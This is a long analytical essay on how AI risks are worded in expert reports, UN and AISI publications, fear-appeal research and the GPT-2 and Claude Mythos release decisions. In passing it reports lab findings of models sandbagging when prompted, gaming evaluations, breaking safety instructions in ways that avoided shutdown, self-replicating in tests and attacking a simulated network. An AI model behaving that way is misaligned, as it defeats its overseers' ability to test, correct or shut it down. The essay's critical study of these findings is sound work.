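Five months before the summit, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published a one-sentence statement that called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because they signed as individuals, nobody had to negotiate on behalf of a country, and the centre could use a far more frightening word than the governments did. The statement gave no probability, date or mechanism, so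 someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign. The centre said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that it wanted to open up discussion. The signatures are good evidence that prominent people were worried, but they do not show whether those people were right.

Nobody had to endorse *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). World leaders had asked for such a report at Bletchley. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed drafts, but the writing team had full discretion over the content. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, of the governments that supported it, or even of Bengio, who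 chaired the work and takes ultimate responsibility for it. People who disagree sharply could therefore contribute. Hinton and Arvind Narayanan were both senior advisers, although Hinton gives a probability of extinction and Narayanan considers such estimates too unreliable for policy.

The UN's scientific panel needed broad agreement on its report, but not unanimity. The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). The members serve in a personal capacity. Their first output, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out in July, and a full report is due in 2027. The preliminary report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The members also affirm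 their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". Readers can tell from such a disclaimer that there was some disagreement, but not who disagreed or about what.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute mostly described its own tests of more than 30 models, so it did not need to settle what the world's experts think.

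### Loss of human control in five texts

All of these texts except the one-sentence statement mention the possibility that people could lose control of AI, but they make quite different claims about it.

| Text | What its authors wrote about control | What kind of claim this is |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | "Substantial risks may arise" from "unintended issues of control" | A shared concern, without evidence |
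| Center for AI Safety statement | Nothing; it names only the outcome, extinction | A demand for priority |
| Bengio and colleagues | AI could operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control", but current systems lack the capabilities for this | A definition and a judgement about present systems |
| United Nations panel | Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI "are lacking", and there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions | A claim about missing safeguards |
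| AISI | Success in tests of self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, with no evidence yet of spontaneous attempts | Results for an ability that evading control would require |

Only some of the five sources support even part of the sentence "Experts agree that AI could escape human control", though all five could easily be cited for it. AISI measured one factor that could contribute to a loss of control, the UN panel pointed to the lack of a defence against it, and Bengio and colleagues judged that it was not yet possible.

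Bengio and colleagues also based that last judgement on evidence published before December 2025, and seven months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't refute the judgement, because their definition requires that there be no clear way to regain control. But anyone who quotes their sentence about "current systems" needs to say when it was written.

A government can also word the same risk differently for different purposes. The UK's AI Security Institute has written of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", but the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, which explains what ministers are doing about AI, describes research into "unintended autonomous behaviour or potential loss of control". Someone who read only the factsheet would have little idea how bad the outcome might be.

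### Results and the claims built on them

AISI reports that AI models' success rate rose from 5% to 60% on simplified versions of the tasks involved in self-replication, which means copying themselves onto other computers. Its benchmark, RepliBench, breaks the process into stages. The five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did well at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep their access. AISI explains that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in reality, or that it would try to unless someone told it to.

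A headline about "a 60% chance that AI escapes" would therefore be wrong in several ways. More careful summaries can also mislead. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the trade association techUK, correctly reports that self-replication is currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. But it defines self-replication as copying "without being explicitly prompted", a behaviour AISI had found no evidence of.

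Three of the texts also describe how models behave in tests, and their wording differs more than their evidence seems to. AISI found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose "when prompted to do so". Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and "find loopholes in evaluations", and infer that dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Their sentence is worth imitating because it gives the observation first and marks the inference with "could". The UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, describes a growing ability to "produce misleading evaluation results that would favour their continued operation". Elsewhere it says without qualification that AI models "are capable of active deception".

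The panel may have had newer evidence, since its report came out five months later. But it also interprets the evidence when it reports that AI systems in laboratories have violated their safety instructions "to avoid being shut down". A tester can record that a system broke an instruction and kept running, but "to avoid" adds a motive, and a model that was trying to finish its task might produce the same record. The panel could have reported the result without taking a position on the motive by writing "In laboratory tests, some AI systems broke safety instructions in ways that kept them from being shut down".

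The panel handles extrapolation better when it writes about the speed of progress. It cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months, then states its condition alongside its prediction: agents will soon complete tasks of days or weeks "if this rate of improvement continues". Its passage on catastrophe separates forecasts from evidence less clearly. The paragraph begins "Looking ahead", which suggests a forecast, but mixes possible future disasters with laboratory findings and violations that have already occurred, so a hurried reader could easily confuse them.

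Bengio and colleagues and the UN panel give little information about their confidence. Unlike the IPCC, they use words such as "plausible", "likely" and "may" in their summaries without tying them to numbers. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. That covers nearly every possible future without ranking any of them, though the report adds detail through forecasts and four scenarios. Bengio and colleagues are more helpful about the type of evidence, explaining that some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, now have robust empirical support, while the case for others rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

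AISI is the most exact because it has the easiest task. It ran most tests 10 times for each model and included error bars where they applied. It warned that its results may underestimate what the models can do and that its report "should not be read as a forecast". Yet the introduction does make a forecast when it calls it "plausible" that the trend "may lead" to AGI in the coming years, hedging the claim twice and giving no number.

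### How the texts report dissent

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, described one disagreement particularly clearly. It stated that experts broadly agreed that the AI of the time could not cause a loss of control, but differed about the next several years. Some considered loss of control in that period implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the result would be so severe. The report did not say how many experts held each view.

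The executive summary of the 2026 edition keeps the point about current systems but leaves out the three camps. It still reports that economists disagree about jobs, with some expecting new work to offset the losses and others expecting much lower employment and wages. A policymaker who reads only the summary could conclude that experts disagree about unemployment but not about losing control of AI, though the opposite would be at least as accurate.

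The UN panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements, but its executive summary presents most findings without noting any. The accompanying press release from the United Nations (2026) makes stronger claims than the summary. In it, Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, called the risks "to our species" too high, while the summary mentions catastrophic outcomes but not a threat to the species. Her wording was also stronger than the nuanced language she asked for in New York that September. Bengio said in the same release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The same is true of many technologies, so his statement has the same weakness as "cannot rule out" used without a definition or an estimate.

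Ressa and Bengio are entitled to their own opinions, and the report's disclaimer allows for them. But readers see these opinions under the panel's name, and most will read the press release rather than the report.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for a problem that no wording can solve. AI abilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments may choose the wrong measure if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive data.

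The 2025 edition described early measures based on limited evidence as potentially ineffective or unnecessary, while the 2026 introduction uses the phrase "ineffective or even harmful". Calling a measure unnecessary implies that the danger never existed, whereas an ineffective or harmful measure may be aimed at a real danger. The new wording therefore gives less support to people who doubt the risks and more to people who doubt regulators.

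The United Nations panel uses the same term but describes only half of the dilemma. It says policymakers need evidence, but by the time they have it "it might be too late". It omits the drawbacks of acting too early, which leaves only a reason to hurry. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, drew that conclusion in the press release, where he said that "the cost of waiting is rising". He may be right, but the panel's mandate forbids it from prescribing policy, and its one-sided version of the dilemma comes close to doing so.

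The evidence may not settle what a government should do. Suppose a safeguard costs £20 million and would halve a possible loss of £1 billion. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of the loss is above 4%. If all the experts put that chance below 1%, or all put it above 10%, the government knows what to do. If their estimates run from 1% to 20%, it has to choose between experts, or wait and hope the range narrows. Waiting makes sense if better evidence is on its way and the loss is unlikely to happen first, but much less sense if the loss is irreversible or nobody is collecting the evidence.

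In 2025, several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. Acting on this doubt had fairly little downside because a company can loosen a filter later if the doubt proves groundless. Outlawing a whole line of research would be harder to undo, so it would need stronger evidence.

Part of the delay is also avoidable. The UN panel points out that developers design most safety tests and choose most of the data that government experts see, which leaves safety largely dependent on "developer goodwill". Rules that make companies report incidents or let in outside testers would produce evidence sooner, and would be useful whether the risk turns out to be large or small. This is the best argument for the panel's view that the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable".

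### Renaming the subject

Governments also make claims about AI through the names they choose. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to leaving out bias. The word "security" also suggests an enemy, though many of the harms people fear from AI don't require one. In practice the institute's work is broader than its name suggests, since it has continued to test for loss of control.

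In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre still evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, but the department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" matters more than the new name because it excludes risks supported only by extrapolation, which settles the evidence dilemma in favour of waiting for stronger evidence.

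The third change was to the name of the technology itself. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms that the order is meant to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the full text, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies don't have to alter existing regulations or contracts.

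The order's stated reason is that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". That reason does not mention risks. In remarks quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, Trump said, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial. It's very powerful." Hindustan Times also attributes to him the motive of improving the public's opinion of AI, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails.

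Critics have objected that the new name causes confusion. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that scientists already use the term for AI far beyond today's models, and that renaming AI does nothing about the public's concerns. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes a "terminology challenge" for organisations that manage AI under unchanged legal definitions.

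The new usage is odd compared with those definitions. For now, the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so a program that recommends films could qualify. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition.

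The main problem for anyone wording a warning is that "Super Intelligence" in the federal vocabulary covers both present models and a future superintelligence. Evan Hubinger said that present models pose a low risk and that he was worried about a future superintelligence. An official repeating his view in federal terms would have to write both that SI is low-risk and that it might kill everyone. Public bodies can avoid this confusion by naming the system they mean and saying what it can do.

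### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials sometimes leave out doubts because they expect the public to trust them less if they admit uncertainty. The psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only a figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

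John Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison during the pandemic, with 10,519 people in several countries. Adding a numerical range to a COVID-19 statistic reduced trust in the number slightly, if at all, and had no effect on trust in the source. In further experiments, a vague statement that the number was uncertain could reduce trust in both, though the effect varied by country and context. In practice, it is better to give a range such as "between 5% and 15%", which loses a speaker very little trust, than to say "this figure is uncertain", which can lose more and tells the reader less.

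These experiments mostly concerned statistics with a margin of error that could be calculated. Warnings about future AI often lack one, so a 2019 study by Lauren Howe and colleagues is a closer comparison. They showed predictions of sea-level rise to a representative sample of Americans. Readers who saw the best and worst cases alongside the most likely one trusted the scientists more than readers who saw only the most likely case. That gain vanished when the scientists added that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify, but the study gives no reason to think this left them less trusted than if they had mentioned no uncertainty at all.

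Audiences may react worse to disagreement between experts than to any other kind of uncertainty. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed the experiments in 2020 and found that error ranges usually had neutral or positive effects on audiences, while reports of conflict among scientists tended to have negative ones. This gives report writers a motive to leave dissent out, but omitting real dissent misleads readers into trusting a false consensus. The finding instead suggests explaining what experts disagree about, because readers told only that "experts disagree" may imagine that everything is in dispute.

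A more trusted message can be less persuasive. In 2022 Kerr and other colleagues gave British participants either a one-sided or a balanced message about nuclear power. People rated the balanced message as more trustworthy, but those who read the one-sided one voted more strongly in favour of nuclear power. In a parallel study of COVID-19 vaccines, participants trusted the two kinds of message equally, and the kind they read made no difference to their willingness to have the vaccine. The nuclear result counts somewhat against Nate Soares's hope that honesty and effectiveness rarely conflict, although he argues for bluntness, and a blunt message can still include its uncertainties.

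### The network test in three sentences

AISI's April test of Claude Mythos Preview is simple enough to report in one sentence for each kind of claim:

- Observed: "In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network, which had no active defenders, in 3 of 10 attempts after testers told it to attack."
- Inferred: "AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it a way in."
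- Disputed: "Security specialists disagree about how much results like this tell us about the risk to real companies."

The third sentence needs the most care because writers can easily put everything uncertain there. In April, AISI was unsure about well-defended networks because it lacked evidence. Calling that a dispute would have suggested that two camps had drawn opposite conclusions from the same results. People do disagree about real companies, and Peter Haigh of the NCSC is readier than Noah Smith to infer a wider risk from the models' demonstrated abilities. A longer version should name both men so that readers can see what the argument is about.

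## Pairing a warning with something people can do

An accurate warning can still fail to tell readers what they can do. Suppose the owner of a small firm reads that an AI model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. She might pay for better protection, or she might decide that hackers will get in anyway and do nothing. Psychologists have studied what leads people to one response or the other since the 1950s. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a threat in order to change what people believe or do.

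### Threat first, then efficacy

The communication researcher Kim Witte set out the main theory of fear appeals, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). She wanted to explain why frightening messages persuade people in some studies and fail in others. She proposed that people make two judgements, one after the other. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes this process step by step.

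People first judge how bad a harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they give it no further thought. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American officials announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but the public hardly responded. People assumed their own homes had less radon than average and underestimated how serious the problem was.

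If the threat seems real, people then judge efficacy, which is whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will use it. Someone who thinks it's already too late will try to control the fear instead of the danger, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or resenting the message as manipulation. In Witte's theory, the threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines whether they act or become defensive.

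According to Witte, people give up at a critical point, when the threat starts to outweigh their confidence that they can deal with it. People who feel fully able to cope never reach that point, so a scarier message makes them act more. People who feel helpless reach it immediately. Those in between act more as the threat grows, until it suddenly seems insurmountable. On this theory, making a warning more frightening can undo its effect unless the speaker also gives people more confidence in the remedy.

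Speakers often leave out what people can do. After the Chernobyl disaster, European officials tried to reassure people that their own countries' reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations, in which 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident and 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

### Whether frightening messages backfire

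*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. Each study compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, those who saw the more frightening message scored an average of 0.29 standard deviations further in the direction it recommended. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of them scored above the comparison group's average, compared with the 50% expected if the message had no effect.

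Messages with an efficacy statement, which assures people that the recommended action works or that they can do it, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without one. Because the smaller effect was still positive, Tannenbaum and colleagues rejected the strong prediction that fear without efficacy backfires. Guides for practitioners still repeat that prediction. For example, ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)* warns that health messages "that don't explain how to reduce a risk can backfire".

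The analysis also gives little support for making messages as frightening as possible. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm from the added fear.

Efficacy statements may not have caused the gap between 0.43 and 0.21, because the studies that included them may have differed from the others in other ways. Some experiments varied efficacy directly, which gives better evidence. In one of the larger experiments, by Wong and Cappella in 2009, a threatening message had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81).

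Average results can also hide failures. *Misinformation lingers in memory* (2017) describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* (2016) notes that defensive reactions may be most common among the people most at risk. A campaign could therefore persuade the average person but fail with those who most need to change.

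Most of these experiments measured what people thought or intended, usually on the same day. A 2024 review of 54 vaccination studies, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies recorded whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021), scholars still disagree about whether fear appeals work. Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote the large analysis, recommends against using fear alone. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), she says training people in the skills they need will probably work better in most contexts.

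Climate researchers have been more sceptical of using fear. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two studies of climate images and symbols. Frightening ones attracted attention but generally failed to motivate "genuine personal engagement". People engaged more with unthreatening images connected to their everyday concerns.

Later work qualifies that conclusion. Is This How You Feel's *Facts don't change people, emotions do* describes a study in which fearful messages made bird watchers more willing to act, but only when the messages were about harm to birds. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 brief interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one that induced negative emotions did the most to increase sharing of climate information, which takes almost no effort. None of the 11 got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

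### Threats that one person cannot remove

Sunscreen protects the person who puts it on, but nobody can buy protection against a superintelligence, and the owner of the small firm can't decide which models OpenAI releases. For threats like these, efficacy depends on other people. Someone who considers writing to a politician has to believe that enough others will write, that the politician will listen, and that the resulting law will work. If a million letters reduced the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, each letter would reduce it by a millionth of a point on average, so a letter-writer could care about the total and still feel that their own letter was pointless.

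Only 13 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed were about the environment or society. The average effect in those 13 was 0.24, close to the overall figure, but the confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.45, so the true effect could be almost zero.

Doctors agree that sunscreen helps, but the AI researchers who answered the 2024 AI Impacts survey were split on whether slowing AI down would. A speaker who says a pause would help is therefore making a contested claim and needs to defend it.

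Witte's categories also don't fit collective threats well. She lists "angry protests" by a nuclear reactor's neighbours as a way of controlling fear, alongside denial. But protest may be all the neighbours can do about the reactor, and protests sometimes change policy. A researcher who counted anger at AI companies as defensiveness could record a successful warning as a failure.

### Fear and hope in articles about AI

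Johanna, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, tested emotional appeals about AI risk in an experiment that randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read an article, and the fourth was a control group. Her survey used questions from 2023 polls by the research group Rethink Priorities, so she ran it in 2023 or soon after, well before the hacks and resignations of 2026.

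All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fearful article covered only the risks. The hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

| What she measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Highest after the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
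| Credibility of the article | Lower for the fearful article, which partly offset its effect on perceived risk |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three articles, and highest after the hopeful one, but the differences between articles were not statistically significant |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Highest after the fearful article |
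| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Slightly higher than in the control group after the fearful and hopeful articles |

The fearful article had its clearest effect at the ends of the seven-point risk scale. Of its readers, 9% rated the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. This is not necessarily a success. Johanna advises communicators to decide whether they want to raise perceived risk as much as possible or only to a certain level. A communicator who wants to avoid both alarmism and complacency would choose the second.

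The group that read the hopeful article showed the most support for AI regulation, but its lead over the other two groups could easily be chance. The claim in an automated summary, posted below Johanna's write-up of the study, that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation" is therefore too strong. Hopeful feelings don't seem to explain the lead, since people who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation. Johanna attributes it at least partly to the article's credibility and to readers' greater confidence that regulation would work. This fits Witte's theory, in which people need both a threat and a remedy they believe in.

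For a pause, however, fearful feelings were associated with more support and hopeful feelings with less, perhaps because people who think the problem is under control see less reason to stop. Campaigners for a regulator and campaigners for a pause might therefore need different articles, even if they agree on every fact about AI.

The study has serious limits, several of which Johanna acknowledges. She tested too many things without firm hypotheses, had trouble choosing her statistical analyses, and asks readers to treat the results with caution. She had not formally published the dissertation when she posted her summary. A commenter pointed out that each emotional appeal had only one article, so something else about an article could have caused the difference. Johanna randomly assigned the articles, but not the feelings or beliefs she used to explain their effects, so those explanations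 are less certain than the differences between groups. She measured opinions and intentions, and nobody knows how many participants contacted a politician or whether they felt the same a month later.

### Fatalism

Witte's theory predicts that some people will stop listening if they hear that AI will probably kill everyone and that they can do nothing about it. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* similarly warns that people who hear no source of hope will feel hopeless. It recommends telling people that they can write to their elected representatives and say the issue will affect their vote. The guide also advises speakers to start from shared values, such as wanting technology to work as intended, and to listen before trying to persuade. It suggests saying "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "AI alignment", pointing to real incidents, avoiding hyperbole and admitting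 uncertainty.

This advice is mostly sensible, though the worry that warnings make people fatalistic has less support than its popularity suggests. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages don't generally backfire, and Johanna's fearful article made people slightly keener to read and talk about AI risk. But one article may be too little to cause despair. Someone who has read a hundred could be much closer to Witte's critical point, and neither study tested the effect of reading that many.

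Speakers can also create fatalism by not saying what the danger depends on. Jacob Coxon's phrase "could kill us all by the end of the decade" gives a threat and a date but no condition. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is at least as frightening, but it implies that people can avoid this outcome by not building it. Readers may doubt that governments could enforce that, but they at least have a proposal to argue about.

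Encouraging facts paired with a warning have to be accurate too. The Center for AI Safety lists the US AI Safety Institute's tests of major models before release as one such fact, but the institute no longer exists under that name, so the line is out of date. Exaggerating what a remedy can do is also complacent, because it understates the remaining risk. A speaker could truthfully tell Californians that their state vetoed one AI safety bill and signed another a year later. That shows legislators can be persuaded, but it doesn't show that the law will prevent a catastrophe.

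### Violence

In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then tried to break into the company's headquarters. Before the attack, the suspect told podcast reporters that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". Abrams (2026) reports these details in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* and describes a manifesto that listed AI executives to kill.

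In July, Abrams argued that apocalyptic talk about AI may be making political violence worse. She reasons that people who think the end is near will accept greater risks and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She compares the attack with the propaganda of Islamic State and with white supremacists who try to hasten society's collapse. She also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. She still wants AI companies to be open about risks, but with "facts and not fear".

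If her account of the interview and the manifesto is right, the attack shows that a belief in extinction from AI can be part of someone's reason for violence. That is enough to take the possibility seriously. It doesn't show where the suspect got the belief, whether frightening language convinced him more than calm arguments did, or whether he would have attacked someone over a different cause. To judge the effect of rhetoric, researchers would need to compare people who hear it with similar people who don't, which they can't do with a single case.

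Abrams chose examples in which apocalyptic belief came with violence, but it rarely does. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans, or roughly 100 million adults, believed they were living in the end times, and almost none of them attack anyone. Her oldest example, Theodore Kaczynski, bombed people for nearly 20 years because he opposed industrial society, long before the present warnings about AI. Still, a message that reaches 100 million people could provoke several attacks even if it pushed only one listener in 20 million towards violence, and no ordinary survey could detect an effect that small.

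Her advice is also hard to apply. Her examples of apocalyptic rhetoric include Altman's remark to a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". That is mild compared with Hubinger's "kill all humans", and a rule against both would exclude most public discussion of severe risks. Changing the tone may not help much either. If the belief in extinction motivates an attacker, an expert who calmly puts the chance at 50% could do as much harm as one who shouts it.

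Witte's theory suggests that speakers who give a grave warning can take a more practical precaution by naming lawful actions and saying plainly that violence is wrong and would not make AI safer. An attacker sees a severe threat and, instead of despairing, wrongly believes he can reduce it by hurting someone. The theory can explain why people act, but not whether the action is right. When a message includes nothing about efficacy, Witte writes, people rely on their own experience and beliefs. Most will do nothing, but a few may come up with something terrible. Nobody has tested whether this precaution prevents attacks, but it adds only one sentence to a warning.

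### The network test with three endings

A writer could end a report of AISI's April test in three ways:

- No request: "After testers told it to attack, an AI model took over a simulated company network, which had no active defenders, in 3 of 10 attempts."
- A vague request: the same sentence, followed by "Businesses must take this threat seriously."
- A specific request: the same sentence, followed by "If you run a small business, turn on automatic updates today and ask whoever manages your network who would notice a break-in at night."

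The first ending suits a news report, but a reader who finds it alarming has to work out the remedy alone. The second is probably no better as a warning, because the owner of the small firm learns how worried to be but not what would help, so she could agree with it and still do nothing.

The third warning gives the dentist two things she can do in a morning. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 for messages that recommended a single action, compared with 0.21 for those that recommended a repeated one. Turning on automatic updates is a single action, while installing every update by hand is a repeated one. The NCSC's advice to patch flaws within hours makes sense for a bank with a security team, but a dentist with no technical staff might conclude that it is impossible and ignore the rest of the advice.

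Nobody has tested these three endings against each other, so their effects are predictions from research on other subjects. A writer who uses the specific ending also claims that the actions will help. Updates fix flaws that software makers know about, but GPT-6 Astra has found flaws that nobody had reported. The April test also couldn't show how often a watchful security team would have stopped the model. The writer can promise that these steps make a break-in harder, but not that they will keep the firm safe.

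Asking people to turn on automatic updates is in proportion to a warning about weakly defended networks, so Soares's complaint that a mild request makes a grave warning look insincere doesn't apply to it. The same request would be absurd as an answer to extinction. A warning about extinction needs a request aimed at whoever can change the outcome, such as "Ask your representative whether they will vote to make AI companies report serious incidents, and tell them that you want an answer before the election." An honest speaker would also say that this is still a small step compared with the threat.

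## When a developer calls its own model too dangerous to release

The developer of an AI model can withhold it, while most other people who warn about the model can only ask somebody else to act. The public also takes a decision to withhold a model as a warning. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Neither company used the phrase "too dangerous to release" in its announcement, though many people remember both as having said it.

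### GPT-2

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, so it could continue almost any passage a person gave it. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It was worried about misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. It released a much smaller version instead.

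OpenAI acknowledged in the post that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics and sometimes made errors such as writing about fires burning under water. It called its decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and noted that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped the decision would give people more time to discuss what such systems might do.

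The word "dangerous" doesn't appear in OpenAI's post. Journalists introduced it and often attributed it to OpenAI. The Guardian's headline that day was that the text generator "may be too dangerous to release, say creators". Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still said OpenAI had declared the model "too dangerous to release". OpenAI had described a worry about what people might do with the model, while acknowledging its doubts, but the headlines presented this as a judgment that the model itself was dangerous.

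OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. The February version had 8% as many parameters (the values a model learns in training) as the full one, according to MIT Technology Review. A version about a quarter of the full size followed in May, and one about half the size in August. At that point OpenAI still planned to release the full model within months, but warned that it might change its plans if people misused the half-size version. It released the full model in November. Selected partners got the larger versions early, including researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, who studied whether statistical methods could detect GPT-2's writing.

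*How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter's account of OpenAI's six-month review, reports that OpenAI found no malicious uses of the GPT-2 versions then available. Yet research by OpenAI's partners had confirmed that the model's output could be as credible as New York Times articles and very difficult to detect. The newsletter also reports that five other groups had rebuilt the complete model.

People now cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, and the record mostly supports them, though less firmly than they suggest. The review covered only the smaller versions, so it couldn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February. The delay may have prevented some harm, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. But the five models rebuilt by other groups make it harder to credit the delay with preventing harm, even though some of those groups also released theirs in stages. Chip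 Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was little use for work that others could copy so easily, but that it might set a precedent.

Outsiders disagreed from the start about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that researchers must consider how people will misuse what they publish. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release because its author felt that this side had received little thoughtful attention, but it did not conclude that OpenAI was wrong.

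### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026 was more definite. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", but eventually aimed to let customers use models of this class at scale. It wrote that it first needed better safeguards to block "the model's most dangerous outputs". It also called the abilities of such models dangerous "in the wrong hands", so both uses of the word are conditional.

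Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report for Mythos, further narrowed the claim that the model was "too dangerous to release". Anthropic had withheld the model largely because of its hacking skills, though according to a footnote, the company's own safety policy did not require this. Anthropic concluded overall that catastrophic risks "remain low". It believed, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model. Its own staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review.

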